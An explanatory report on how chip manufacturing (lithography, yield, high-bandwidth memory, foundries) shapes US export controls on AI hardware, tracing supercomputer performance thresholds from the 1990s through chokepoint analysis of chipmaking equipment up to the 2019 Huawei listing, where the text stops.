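# How knowledge of chip manufacturing shapes export controls on AI hardware

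## How an AI chip is made and how an export control works

Export controls on AI hardware are government rules that restrict sales abroad of AI chips, the processors that do the large matrix multiplications AI models run on. They also cover the memory, machines and manufacturing services these chips require. The United States has the most extensive controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls most exports of commercial technology, has expanded them in steps since October 2022, chiefly to limit the computing power that companies from China can obtain. Many of these rules concern physical quantities, such as the area of a piece of silicon or the number of bytes a stack of memory can move per second. Understanding why the limits are set where they are requires some knowledge of how chips are made.

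### From design file to finished processor

A chip is a small, thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, and the wires between them. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. Factories, called fabs, print the same circuit dozens or hundreds of times on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across, then saw the wafer into rectangles called dies. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts more than 1,000 steps in the supply chain for advanced chips, across numerous countries.

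Making a chip begins with designing it on a computer. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout, the exact position of every transistor and wire. For standard parts of the circuit, they license ready-made blocks, called core IP. The markets for design software and core IP are small and concentrated. The ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026) puts the combined revenue from design software, licensed blocks and design services at $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts US firms' share at 96 percent of design software and 52 percent of core IP, with another 43 percent of core IP held by the British company Arm, though its data date from about 2021.

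Nvidia and AMD, the two best-known American designers of AI chips, are called "fabless" because they own no chip factories, or fabs. They send their finished layouts to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry builds each chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above, and repeats much the same cycle of operations for each layer.

Lithography machines pattern the wafer by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the layout of one layer, onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer detail. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and pass it through a film of water to sharpen the image. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres. A fab without EUV can still print very fine lines by splitting one layer over several exposures, which is called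 multiple patterning, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

Lithography machines come from fewer suppliers than any other kind of chipmaking machine. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts its revenue at $27.5 billion in a world equipment market of $136.2 billion. CSET gives Dutch firms 79 percent of the 2024 lithography market and Japanese firms 17 percent, while TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, gives ASML alone about 94 percent. They presumably define the market differently, but on either estimate the rest of the world supplies very little. An EUV machine has over 100,000 components, according to TrendForce, and ASML makes only about 15 percent of them itself, so a competitor would also have to reproduce what ASML's suppliers make.

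After lithography, etching machines cut the printed pattern into the material underneath. In most advanced processes they do this with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Deposition machines then coat the wafer with the next thin film of metal or insulator, and polishing machines flatten the surface before the cycle starts again. According to CSET, American firms had 59 percent of the market for dry etching machines in 2024, 61 percent for deposition and 60 percent for polishing. Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply* names two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron as the "big three" of etching and deposition. Chinese suppliers had 11 percent of the dry etching market in 2024. Their share of deposition rose from 2 percent in 2019 to 7 percent, but they held less than 1 percent of atomic layer deposition, which builds films an atomic layer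 at a time and which the most advanced processes need. CSET cautions that market share trails innovation and is a poor guide to what a particular company can build.

Between steps, other machines measure the width of lines, the thickness of films and the alignment of each layer with the one below, and check for stray particles. A wafer spends months in the fab, and an undetected error in an early layer can ruin everything on top of it. Dataquest names KLA, also American, as the leading maker of these machines.

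All this measuring protects the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, and the yield is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose a fab has one such defect for every ten square centimetres. A die of one square centimetre, about the size of a phone chip, then works 90 percent of the time, and a die of eight square centimetres, about the size of the H100, works 45 percent of the time. In a second fab with five times as many defects, the small die still yields 61 percent, but the large one yields only 2 percent. A wafer holds only about sixty of the large dies, so the first fab would get 28 good ones from each wafer and the second about one.

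Real yields are higher than the formula predicts because designers allow for defects. The H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the main server version uses only 132, so Nvidia can switch off a few defective blocks and still sell the die. Yield still falls as dies get larger, however, which makes large AI chips difficult to make for a fab whose processes are not yet under control.

Fabs describe how fine a process is by its node, such as "7 nanometres". Decades ago the number roughly matched a dimension of the transistor, but now it is only a label. The finest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre process repeat about every 40 nanometres, and in 2021 Intel renamed the next version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7" to bring its names into line with its rivals'. A smaller number means a newer and denser process within one company, but is at best a rough guide when comparing processes from different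 companies.

A transistor's shape is harder to relabel than its node. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, and the gate, the electrode that turns the current on and off, lies on top. As transistors shrank towards 20 nanometres on the node scale, a gate on one side no longer shut the current off properly, and the leakage wasted power. Manufacturers responded by standing the channel upright as a thin fin with the gate around three sides of it (a FinFET), and in the newest processes the gate surrounds the channel completely. Both designs are non-planar. US rules treat a logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) as an advanced-node chip if its node is 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or if its transistors are non-planar.

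TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's and AMD's leading chips, had 75 percent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, against 6 percent for South Korea's Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 percent for the quarter before. Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, puts Taiwan as a whole at over 78 percent in *Taiwan at the Core*. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, expects TSMC to reach 44 percent this year of a wider industry that includes companies running fabs for their own products. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably above 75 percent, because Counterpoint's figure includes older processes, where TSMC has many more competitors.

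An AI chip combines a processor die with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies with vertical wires running through them. An AI model has to read billions of stored numbers for every word it produces, and the processor can't do arithmetic until those numbers arrive. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, therefore often limits the chip's speed. In the packaging step, the manufacturer mounts the processor and several stacks of HBM side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000 wafers a month for it.

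Three companies share the HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung 50 and 33 percent of sales in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron 18 percent (the figures are rounded). HBM is built from DRAM, a more general type of memory. CXMT, the leading Chinese DRAM maker, had 10 percent of the DRAM market in the same quarter, up from 4 percent a year earlier, but does not appear in the HBM ranking. Ordinary packaging is far less concentrated, and by CSET's count, four of the ten largest packaging and testing contractors in 2024 had their headquarters in China.

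### The legal instruments

An export control usually requires exporters to ask permission. BIS takes its authority mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and keeps a control list, in which each entry has a code and a technical description. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips and, since BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), HBM. Entry 3B001 covers much of the chipmaking equipment. An exporter compares the product with the list and then looks at the destination. If that combination requires a licence, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for an answer before shipping. The same duty applies to "reexports" from one foreign country to another and to transfers between two parties inside the same foreign country.

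How much a licence requirement restricts trade depends on the review policy, the standard by which officials judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they presume neither outcome. The same product can fall under two policies. The eCFR's *Regional stability*, a section of the US export regulations as they stood in June 2026, applies a presumption of approval to HBM for a factory in China if the factory's ultimate parent company is headquartered outside China and the other countries in the same group. Otherwise, it applies a presumption of denial.

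Changing the review policy can matter as much as changing the list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and chips of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The chips stayed on the list, and exporters still had to meet conditions, including an independent laboratory test in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the volume that American customers receive. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of success. A presumption of denial evidently deters some companies from applying.

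The destination test relies on groups of countries. The important one for AI hardware is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules add it by name. A control on every sale to such a country is a countrywide control. For AI chips, it also covers sales elsewhere to companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement applies to these companies' subsidiaries in any country, as it has since November 2023.

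Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, often even with goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely. BIS added 140 names in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. That month's additions included Hwatsing, the company behind almost all of China's recent gains in polishing machines. A list of names is precise, but officials have to know who the real buyer is, and setting up a new company is quicker than amending a regulation.

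The critical factories are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so US export controls would have limited reach if they covered only goods from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to foreign-made items that meet two conditions. Under the BIS regulation, the first is that the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. The second is that the item is going to a particular country or buyer, depending on the version of the rule. Some versions are very broad. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* describes one for certain companies on the Entity List that applies when the seller knows the item will go into any part or equipment that the listed company makes, buys or orders.

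The rule works because of the market shares described on the previous pages. To stay outside it, a foundry would have to do without American design software and American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, and no leading-edge foundry does. So the United States can claim authority over a chip that a Taiwanese company makes with a Dutch lithography machine and Korean memory. Other governments may not welcome this claim. The US regulation exempts some equipment when it is exported from a country with equivalent controls, provided the exporter does not belong to a company from Macau or a country in group D:5.

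### Where a control can act

Khan's 2021 brief listed the points in the supply chain where a government could intervene, from chipmaking machines, materials and design software to finished chips and cloud computing. Most of the US effort since then has gone into five of them, which take different kinds of knowledge to control: the finished chip, its memory, chipmaking machines, the manufacturing service and remote use.

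To control finished chips, BIS needs a measurable property that separates AI chips from the processors in games consoles and laptops. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip does per second with the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. To choose the threshold, BIS has to know which properties a designer can easily change and which of them matter to the customer's AI work, as well as the specifications of current products. A company that already switches off defective blocks, for example, can also switch off a few working ones and offer a chip just below the limit.

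Buyers get HBM either inside a finished AI chip or as separate stacks. A Chinese company that has its own processor dies needs the separate stacks. Rule-writers must therefore know which measurable properties distinguish HBM from ordinary memory, how much performance a processor loses without it, and whether a buyer could remove usable stacks from a finished package. The control also depends heavily on the foreign direct product rule, since two of the three suppliers are Korean.

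Controls on equipment act more slowly, because they don't affect the chips a country can buy this year but considerably limit those it can make in five years' time. They are hard to target because the same machine often serves old and new processes. An immersion DUV machine that prints chips for cars can, with multiple patterning, also print advanced ones. Whoever designs the controls has to work out which machines an advanced process requires, who else sells them, and how long they keep running without spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. American, Dutch and Japanese firms together held over 90 percent of the equipment market in an earlier count by CSET, so the controls involve three governments.

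A Chinese chip designer needs no machines if a foreign foundry will do the manufacturing. The foundry receives a layout and the customer's description of its purpose, which may be false. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres until they can show otherwise, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how a further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer is from certain countries. For the presumption to work, the facts used to rebut it must be ones that a foundry or packaging firm can check for itself, such as the number of transistors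 on the die or the presence of HBM in the package.

A company in China can use AI chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre in another country and training its models over the internet. Cloud access came last in Khan's list of options. Under the rule of November 2026, exporters now need a licence to export AI chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

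The relevant knowledge here is more about how operators run large computers than about fabs. Operators can spread one job over several buildings, so the threshold applies to linked data centres taken together. They also run very different jobs on the same chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. To rely on the exemption, an operator has to know what its customers are computing as well as who owns them.

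## Speed limits on supercomputers, from the 1990s to 2015

Governments set numerical limits on whole computers long before they set them on AI chips. Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly every computer sale to communist countries. By then, factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted these controls on the IBM PC-XT and similar machines. It still wanted to keep supercomputers from hostile governments, which could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines, so it needed a rule to distinguish supercomputers from personal computers.

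*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces the first rule to 1984, when the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of a list of the ten or so fastest supercomputers. New computers joined the list if they exceeded 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second. The two governments never published the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991, a published limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) replaced the list.

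### Composite theoretical performance

MTOPS were the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), which exporters worked out from a computer's specifications without running a program on it. They began with R, the most operations each processor could complete per second, in millions. They then multiplied R by a factor for the length of the numbers, L = 1/3 + w/96, where w is the length in bits. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. (The AI chip limits of 2022 also combine speed with length, though in a simpler way.) Finally, they added up the processors. If these shared one memory, the fastest counted in full and every other at three quarters:

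CTP = P<sub>1</sub> + 0.75 × (P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>3</sub> + … + P<sub>n</sub>), where P = R × L for each processor.

Eight processors of 4,000 MTOPS each thus counted as a computer of 25,000 MTOPS rather than 32,000. The discount reflects the time that processors lose waiting for one another. For large machines whose processors had separate memories, the weights fell further, reaching 0.30 for the 257th processor and beyond.

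Fixed speed limits went out of date quickly. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. It settled with Japan on 1,500, and was reviewing the limit again a year after that change took effect.

### Choosing the number

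As part of that review, the Commerce Department paid for the study by Goodman and his colleagues, who had about three months to recommend a limit. They started from three premises that had to hold: some problems important to national security require a very fast computer, some hostile countries could make use of one, and the machines can be controlled. They derived an upper and a lower bound for any workable limit from the first and third premises.

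The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a hostile country can get anyway, either because it builds such machines itself or because they are too common to control. Goodman and colleagues admitted that "too common" is partly a judgement. They considered a machine's size, the number sold, who sold it and how easily a buyer could enlarge it. Digital Equipment Corporation sold all its models through resellers and dealers, so no single company always knew where a computer ended up. Owners of the Cray CS6400 could add processors, up to 64, while it was running, so a control on the model as shipped would have had little effect.

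Home-built supercomputers were slower, but India managed to build them without an advanced chip industry of its own. Its weather bureau had installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists away from it. Indian engineers responded by joining commercial processors together, and in 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which could do 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second. By 1995 more than 30 Param systems were running, some of them in Canada, Germany and Russia.

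To find the upper bound, the team asked people who did military computing for the smallest machine that could do their job usefully, then looked up its CTP. The answer often depended on how soon they needed the result. A computer that takes a week to break a code is of little use if the message matters only for a day. These minimum requirements don't rise with time, because a problem of a given size doesn't come to need a faster machine, and they tend to fall as programmers find better methods. The upper bound is the lowest requirement that is still above the lower bound. A limit between the two covers every application that can still be controlled, without making exporters get licenses for machines that can't be.

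The team put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996, 7,600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found two groups of applications above it. The first, which included radar image processing and sonar development, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and the second, which included military weather forecasting, at about 10,000. In 1995 there was therefore a narrow range in which to set a limit, but the lower bound was expected to pass the start of the first group in about two years.

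When the lower bound rises past the computing power an application needs, a limit can no longer restrict that application, and the upper bound moves up to the next one. The method fails when no important applications remain above the lower bound. Many had already fallen below it, since a large share of the roughly 600 research and testing applications in the study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues thought that code-breaking and first-generation nuclear weapons could no longer justify a limit. They warned that the method would also fail if the fastest computers were built from parts too common to control, because there would be no gap in which to set a limit. They recommended repeating the study at least once a year.

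The government adopted part of the study's approach. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, required a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian and above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military. The civilian limit matched the level at which the first group of applications began. The military limit was well below the study's lower bound, in a range where the study considered machines uncontrollable. In May 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, acknowledged that computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as the study had predicted.

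Splitting the limit by type of buyer also shifted work to exporters, who had to find out which type each customer was. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress and now the Government Accountability Office, pointed out in *Export Controls* that this was particularly hard in China. GAO also reports that an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine in 1998 for selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

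GAO's larger objection was to the second premise. In September 1998 it found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out how particular countries might use fast computers for military purposes, or what performance those uses would require. The Stanford researchers had left that question to the intelligence agencies. For a later study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), they asked those agencies and got few answers. They still judged the controls viable but "much weaker than in the past" because they found few applications that were very important, within a hostile country's reach and dependent on a computer that could be controlled.

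### How the gap closed

In August 2000 President Clinton raised the limit for the third tier to 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the reasoning was based almost entirely on the lower bound. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, one rated at 6,100 was due that autumn, and manufacturers expected that by early 2001 they would be widely selling eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS, just below the new limit.

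A buyer who wanted more than 28,000 MTOPS could join ordinary computers with network cables and free software. The government's technical advisers had reported in May 1999 that such clusters reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. According to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, and university courses around the world taught the necessary programming. One Indian computing centre on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design.

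Livermore reported that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building it, because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some problems also don't divide into pieces that separate computers can work on. The 1995 study gives the example of a new type of submarine-hunting sonar, which needed at least 120,000 MTOPS and ran at only 10 percent efficiency on massively parallel machines. A limit on single fast computers could still do some good for work like this, but the two bounds had crossed for work that divides easily.

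The law also required the president to report on every significant military use of the computers he was freeing from export controls. GAO counted 22 uses in the August 2000 report, while the 1998 study listed 172 that had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The omission mattered less for the limit than GAO's criticism suggests, since a full list would not have made an eight-processor server easier to control. But the Defense Department could have used it to see which foreign capabilities to prepare for, which is why GAO recommended a study of countermeasures.

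The limit rose to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the justification inadequate, and its *Export Controls* (2002) asked for more thorough analysis. According to IT World Canada, the argument for 190,000 was again a forthcoming product, servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. The threshold for a sensitive computer had grown almost a thousandfold in eleven years.

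### Adjusted peak performance

By 2000, officials and manufacturers were telling GAO that CTP, the unit used to set the limits, depended too heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast data moved inside the machine. GAO collected a dozen ideas for a replacement, and most had an obvious flaw. Counting processors would have been simple, but engineers could not agree on what a processor was. A standard test program would have measured real speed, but the result changed with the operating system, and designers could have built machines to evade it. Other ideas included measuring the links between computers and the rate at which a processor reads its memory. US officials returned to both measures when they wrote limits for AI chips and memory two decades later.

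The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), took effect in the United States in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty governments that coordinate their export controls, had adopted it. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that CTP had come to overstate machines made from ordinary processors, compared with true vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and on the programs that concerned the government it came much closer to its theoretical speed. CTP had also become so complicated that experts disagreed about the right value for a given computer. The new formula is

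APP = W<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

where R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of floating-point operations per second (teraflops), and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). Only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more count, so a processor that works only with shorter numbers, as many AI calculations do, scores zero.

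Take an AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completing two operations per cycle. Its R is 0.0052 teraflops and its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156 WT. A server with four of them scores 0.00624 WT. The guide then works out two large machines that use the same processor:

| Machine | Connection | APP |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of four-processor servers, any number | Ordinary Ethernet | 0.00624 WT |
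| Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors | Cray's own network | 1.597 WT |

The Cray exceeded the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT. A cluster of 256 servers has the same 1,024 processors and the same theoretical peak, but it is rated as a single server because, under the rules, exporters do not add together the performance of computers joined by standard networks. BIS had carried this exclusion over from the old system. APP therefore defined specialised supercomputers more precisely but did not solve the cluster problem that GAO had identified.

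### The Intel refusal

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) used this opening to build Tianhe-2, the fastest computer in the world from June 2013. It contained 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, connected by a network that NUDT had designed. Its peak was about 55,000 teraflops, or some 16,500 WT, but nobody exported the whole machine. A single Xeon Phi rated about 0.3 WT and a Xeon about 0.06, so each chip on its own would have been under even the 2006 limit.

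The United States therefore acted against the buyer. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it would need a licence to supply chips for Tianhe-2 and related projects. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 BIS put NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List, saying it believed their Tianhe machines were being used in nuclear explosive activities. Intel confirmed the refusal that April.

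NUDT had planned to roughly double Tianhe-2's speed with newer Intel chips in 2015. It designed its own accelerator instead, and the upgraded machine entered the Top500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, in June 2018. The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by about three years.

Despite the American refusal to allow Intel's sales, a Chinese computer took first place in the Top500 ranking in June 2016. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, reached 93,000 teraflops on the standard test, nearly three times Tianhe-2's result, using 40,960 processors of Chinese design. The Chinese programme was well under way before the refusal, since an earlier Sunway machine had used Chinese processors in 2011. The refusal probably strengthened the case for funding the programme, though some commentators credited it with creating a competitor.

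TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggests. Its builders had caught up with Intel in arithmetic speed sooner than in the rest of the machine. Each processor could do about three trillion operations per second but read only about 137 billion bytes per second from memory. On a second test, which depends much more on memory, TaihuLight reached 371 teraflops, while Tianhe-2 reached 580.

None of the four organisations on the 2015 list helped build TaihuLight. In April 2021, BIS added the Shanghai centre that designed its processor and the Wuxi centre that housed the machine.

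## Finding the chokepoints in chip production, 2018 to 2022

China's National University of Defense Technology designed its own accelerator after the United States refused to let Intel sell it chips in 2015, and no limit on American chips could have prevented that. But a chip design is useless without a factory that can make it, and Chinese factories relied on foreign machines. In 2018 the United States imposed strict export controls on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company that was installing equipment in a new $6 billion fab. American and Dutch equipment makers immediately withdrew their support staff, and Jinhua halted operations.

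In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a Brookings Institution paper, Khan and Flynn (2020) cite Jinhua as a precedent and propose doing something similar to every advanced fab in China.

### The case for controlling equipment first

Khan and Flynn begin with the small number of companies at the leading edge. In 2019, 94 chipmakers had or planned capacity at 180 nanometres or below, 26 at 45 nanometres, 12 at 16 nanometres and only three at 5 nanometres. A leading-edge fab cost more than $10 billion, so the world could support only a few. New ones in China would therefore displace fabs in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

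Chinese companies were still far behind. They had 15.2 percent of the world's fab capacity counted in wafers but only 3 percent counted in transistors, a measure that gives more weight to finer processes. Even the 3 percent figure was probably too high, because the data included planned capacity and much of SMIC's 14-nanometre capacity had not been built. But SMIC was receiving state support worth over 40 percent of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3 percent for Intel, Samsung and TSMC. With enough money and unrestricted access to foreign machines, it might catch up.

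The machines were the weak point in this plan. Khan and Flynn put equipment at as much as 80 percent of the cost of building a fab, while an American industry estimate is 57 percent. Chinese firms supplied only about 2 percent of this equipment, and firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominated the rest. If the three governments refused licences, China could not build new advanced fabs, and its existing ones would decline as their machines wore out because the manufacturers could no longer repair them. Khan and Flynn calculated that if China lost all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below, its share of the world's transistor output would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. This result depends on their assumption that Chinese engineers could not keep the machines running by themselves.

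China would then have to keep importing advanced chips, almost all of them from firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Those three governments could refuse chips to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies and let everyone else in China buy them. Khan and Flynn considered these other sales essential, because if foreign suppliers cut off chips while Chinese fabs could still buy machines, those fabs would gain a captive market. They therefore thought controls on chips might be inadvisable until the controls on equipment had worked. The United States introduced both at once in October 2022.

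The paper proposed a threshold of 45 nanometres. In his policy brief of January 2021, Khan compared it with three others:

| Control covers processes at or below | Equipment those processes need | Cost of using chips from outside the control, relative to 5 nm chips | China's projected equipment purchases for those processes, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion DUV lithography | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
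| 28 nm | Immersion DUV; tools for new transistor materials | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | EUV lithography | Less than 2 times | None |

A threshold of 45 nanometres would leave China with the worst chips, but it would cost equipment makers the most in lost sales, and SMIC already had substantial capacity at 40 nanometres. A threshold of 5 nanometres would cost them nothing but do little, since chips just above that size are nearly as good. Khan thought a threshold of 28 or 16 nanometres would stay effective for longer. At 16 nanometres, lost sales would be about a ninth of those at 45, and China was making no comprehensive effort to build its own equipment for such processes. The United States later set its threshold for logic chips at about 16 nanometres.

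### What makes an input a chokepoint

CSET needed a survey of the whole industry to decide which of the many kinds of machine and material to control. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging, and divides the inputs into equipment, materials, design software and licensed circuit blocks. It breaks each part down further, with a dozen entries for lithography alone. For most types of equipment, it records the 2019 market size, the leading firms, the Chinese share and the finest process that Chinese products could handle. American firms accounted for 39 percent of the whole chain and Chinese firms for 6 percent, weighted by the value that each segment adds.

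Market share alone does not identify a chokepoint. Only American firms made the systems that mark wafers with a laser, but the technology is simple and China could readily develop it. American firms also had nearly the whole market for design software, but Chinese companies could go on using pirated copies, so Khan recommended controls on the software for Chinese chip designers only as a fallback. Taken together, the two CSET publications apply four criteria:

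1. **Necessity.** A fab cannot mass-produce advanced chips without the input, and no other tool does the same job.
2. **Allied supply.** Only the United States and its allies produce it, and all the producing countries will join the control.
3. **Difficulty of replacement.** China cannot make a version fit for mass production and would need years to develop one.
4. **Specificity.** Fabs use it mainly for advanced processes, so a control does little harm to ordinary chipmaking.

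Khan advised against any control that failed on either allied supply or difficulty of replacement. Specificity has less effect on whether a control works than on how much else it stops.

Replacement is the hardest of these to assess because it requires a forecast. A companion brief from CSET lists what could speed China up: foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, engineers with experience abroad, and fabs willing to test unfinished machines. Money was the least scarce, since available subsidies probably exceeded what China's small equipment industry could absorb. Chinese toolmakers had more trouble finding customers, because a machine needs years of trials in a working fab before it is ready for mass production.

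EUV lithography meets all four criteria. Fabs need it to mass-produce chips at 5 nanometres, while immersion DUV, the next best method, reaches about 7. ASML is the only supplier, so the Dutch government can stop sales by itself. China's Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) had reportedly built a lithography machine for 90-nanometre chips, but no fab was using it for mass production. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine and might never manage it. The United States and Germany could lengthen that time by withholding light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. It is too early to judge the forecast, but CSET found that in 2024 SMEE had only 4 percent of the market even for i-line machines, which print much older kinds of chips.

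Dry etching is just as necessary, and China's share in 2019 was also small, at under 3 percent for machines that etch insulators and under 1 percent for those that etch conductors. But Khan and colleagues note that TSMC was using machines from a Chinese company, AMEC, in its 7- and 5-nanometre processes. TSMC did not use them for the finest features, but a company that can supply the world's leading foundry can presumably supply SMIC. The United States had recognised in 2016 that China had its own supplier, and took dry etching machines off its control list. Controlling them again would have cost American firms sales and given AMEC new customers.

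One type of dry etching, atomic layer etching, did qualify as a chokepoint. It removes material one atomic layer at a time, which is important for the smallest features in processes below 10 nanometres. American, Japanese and British firms made these machines, and Chinese firms did not. It was reasonable to control this type, though a control on all etching machines would have been a mistake.

### The blocked EUV sale

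The American government tried to use the clearest of these chokepoints before CSET had published its criteria. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law let them require a licence if American parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, but a Commerce Department audit found that the parts did not exceed that share.

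That left the United States to persuade the Dutch government. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government decided not to renew it.

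ASML continued to ship older machines to China and expected its sales there to grow in 2020. Khan and Flynn thought that without EUV machines, Chinese fabs would not get beyond 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future. SMIC was only starting to produce at 14 nanometres, so it could still advance with the machines it could buy.

### The Huawei rule

BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List in May 2019, but the listing didn't cover the many chips that Huawei designed itself and had TSMC make in Taiwan. Khan reports that the leading American chip firms had median revenue declines of 4 to 9 percent from lost sales, while Huawei began to buy from suppliers in other countries.

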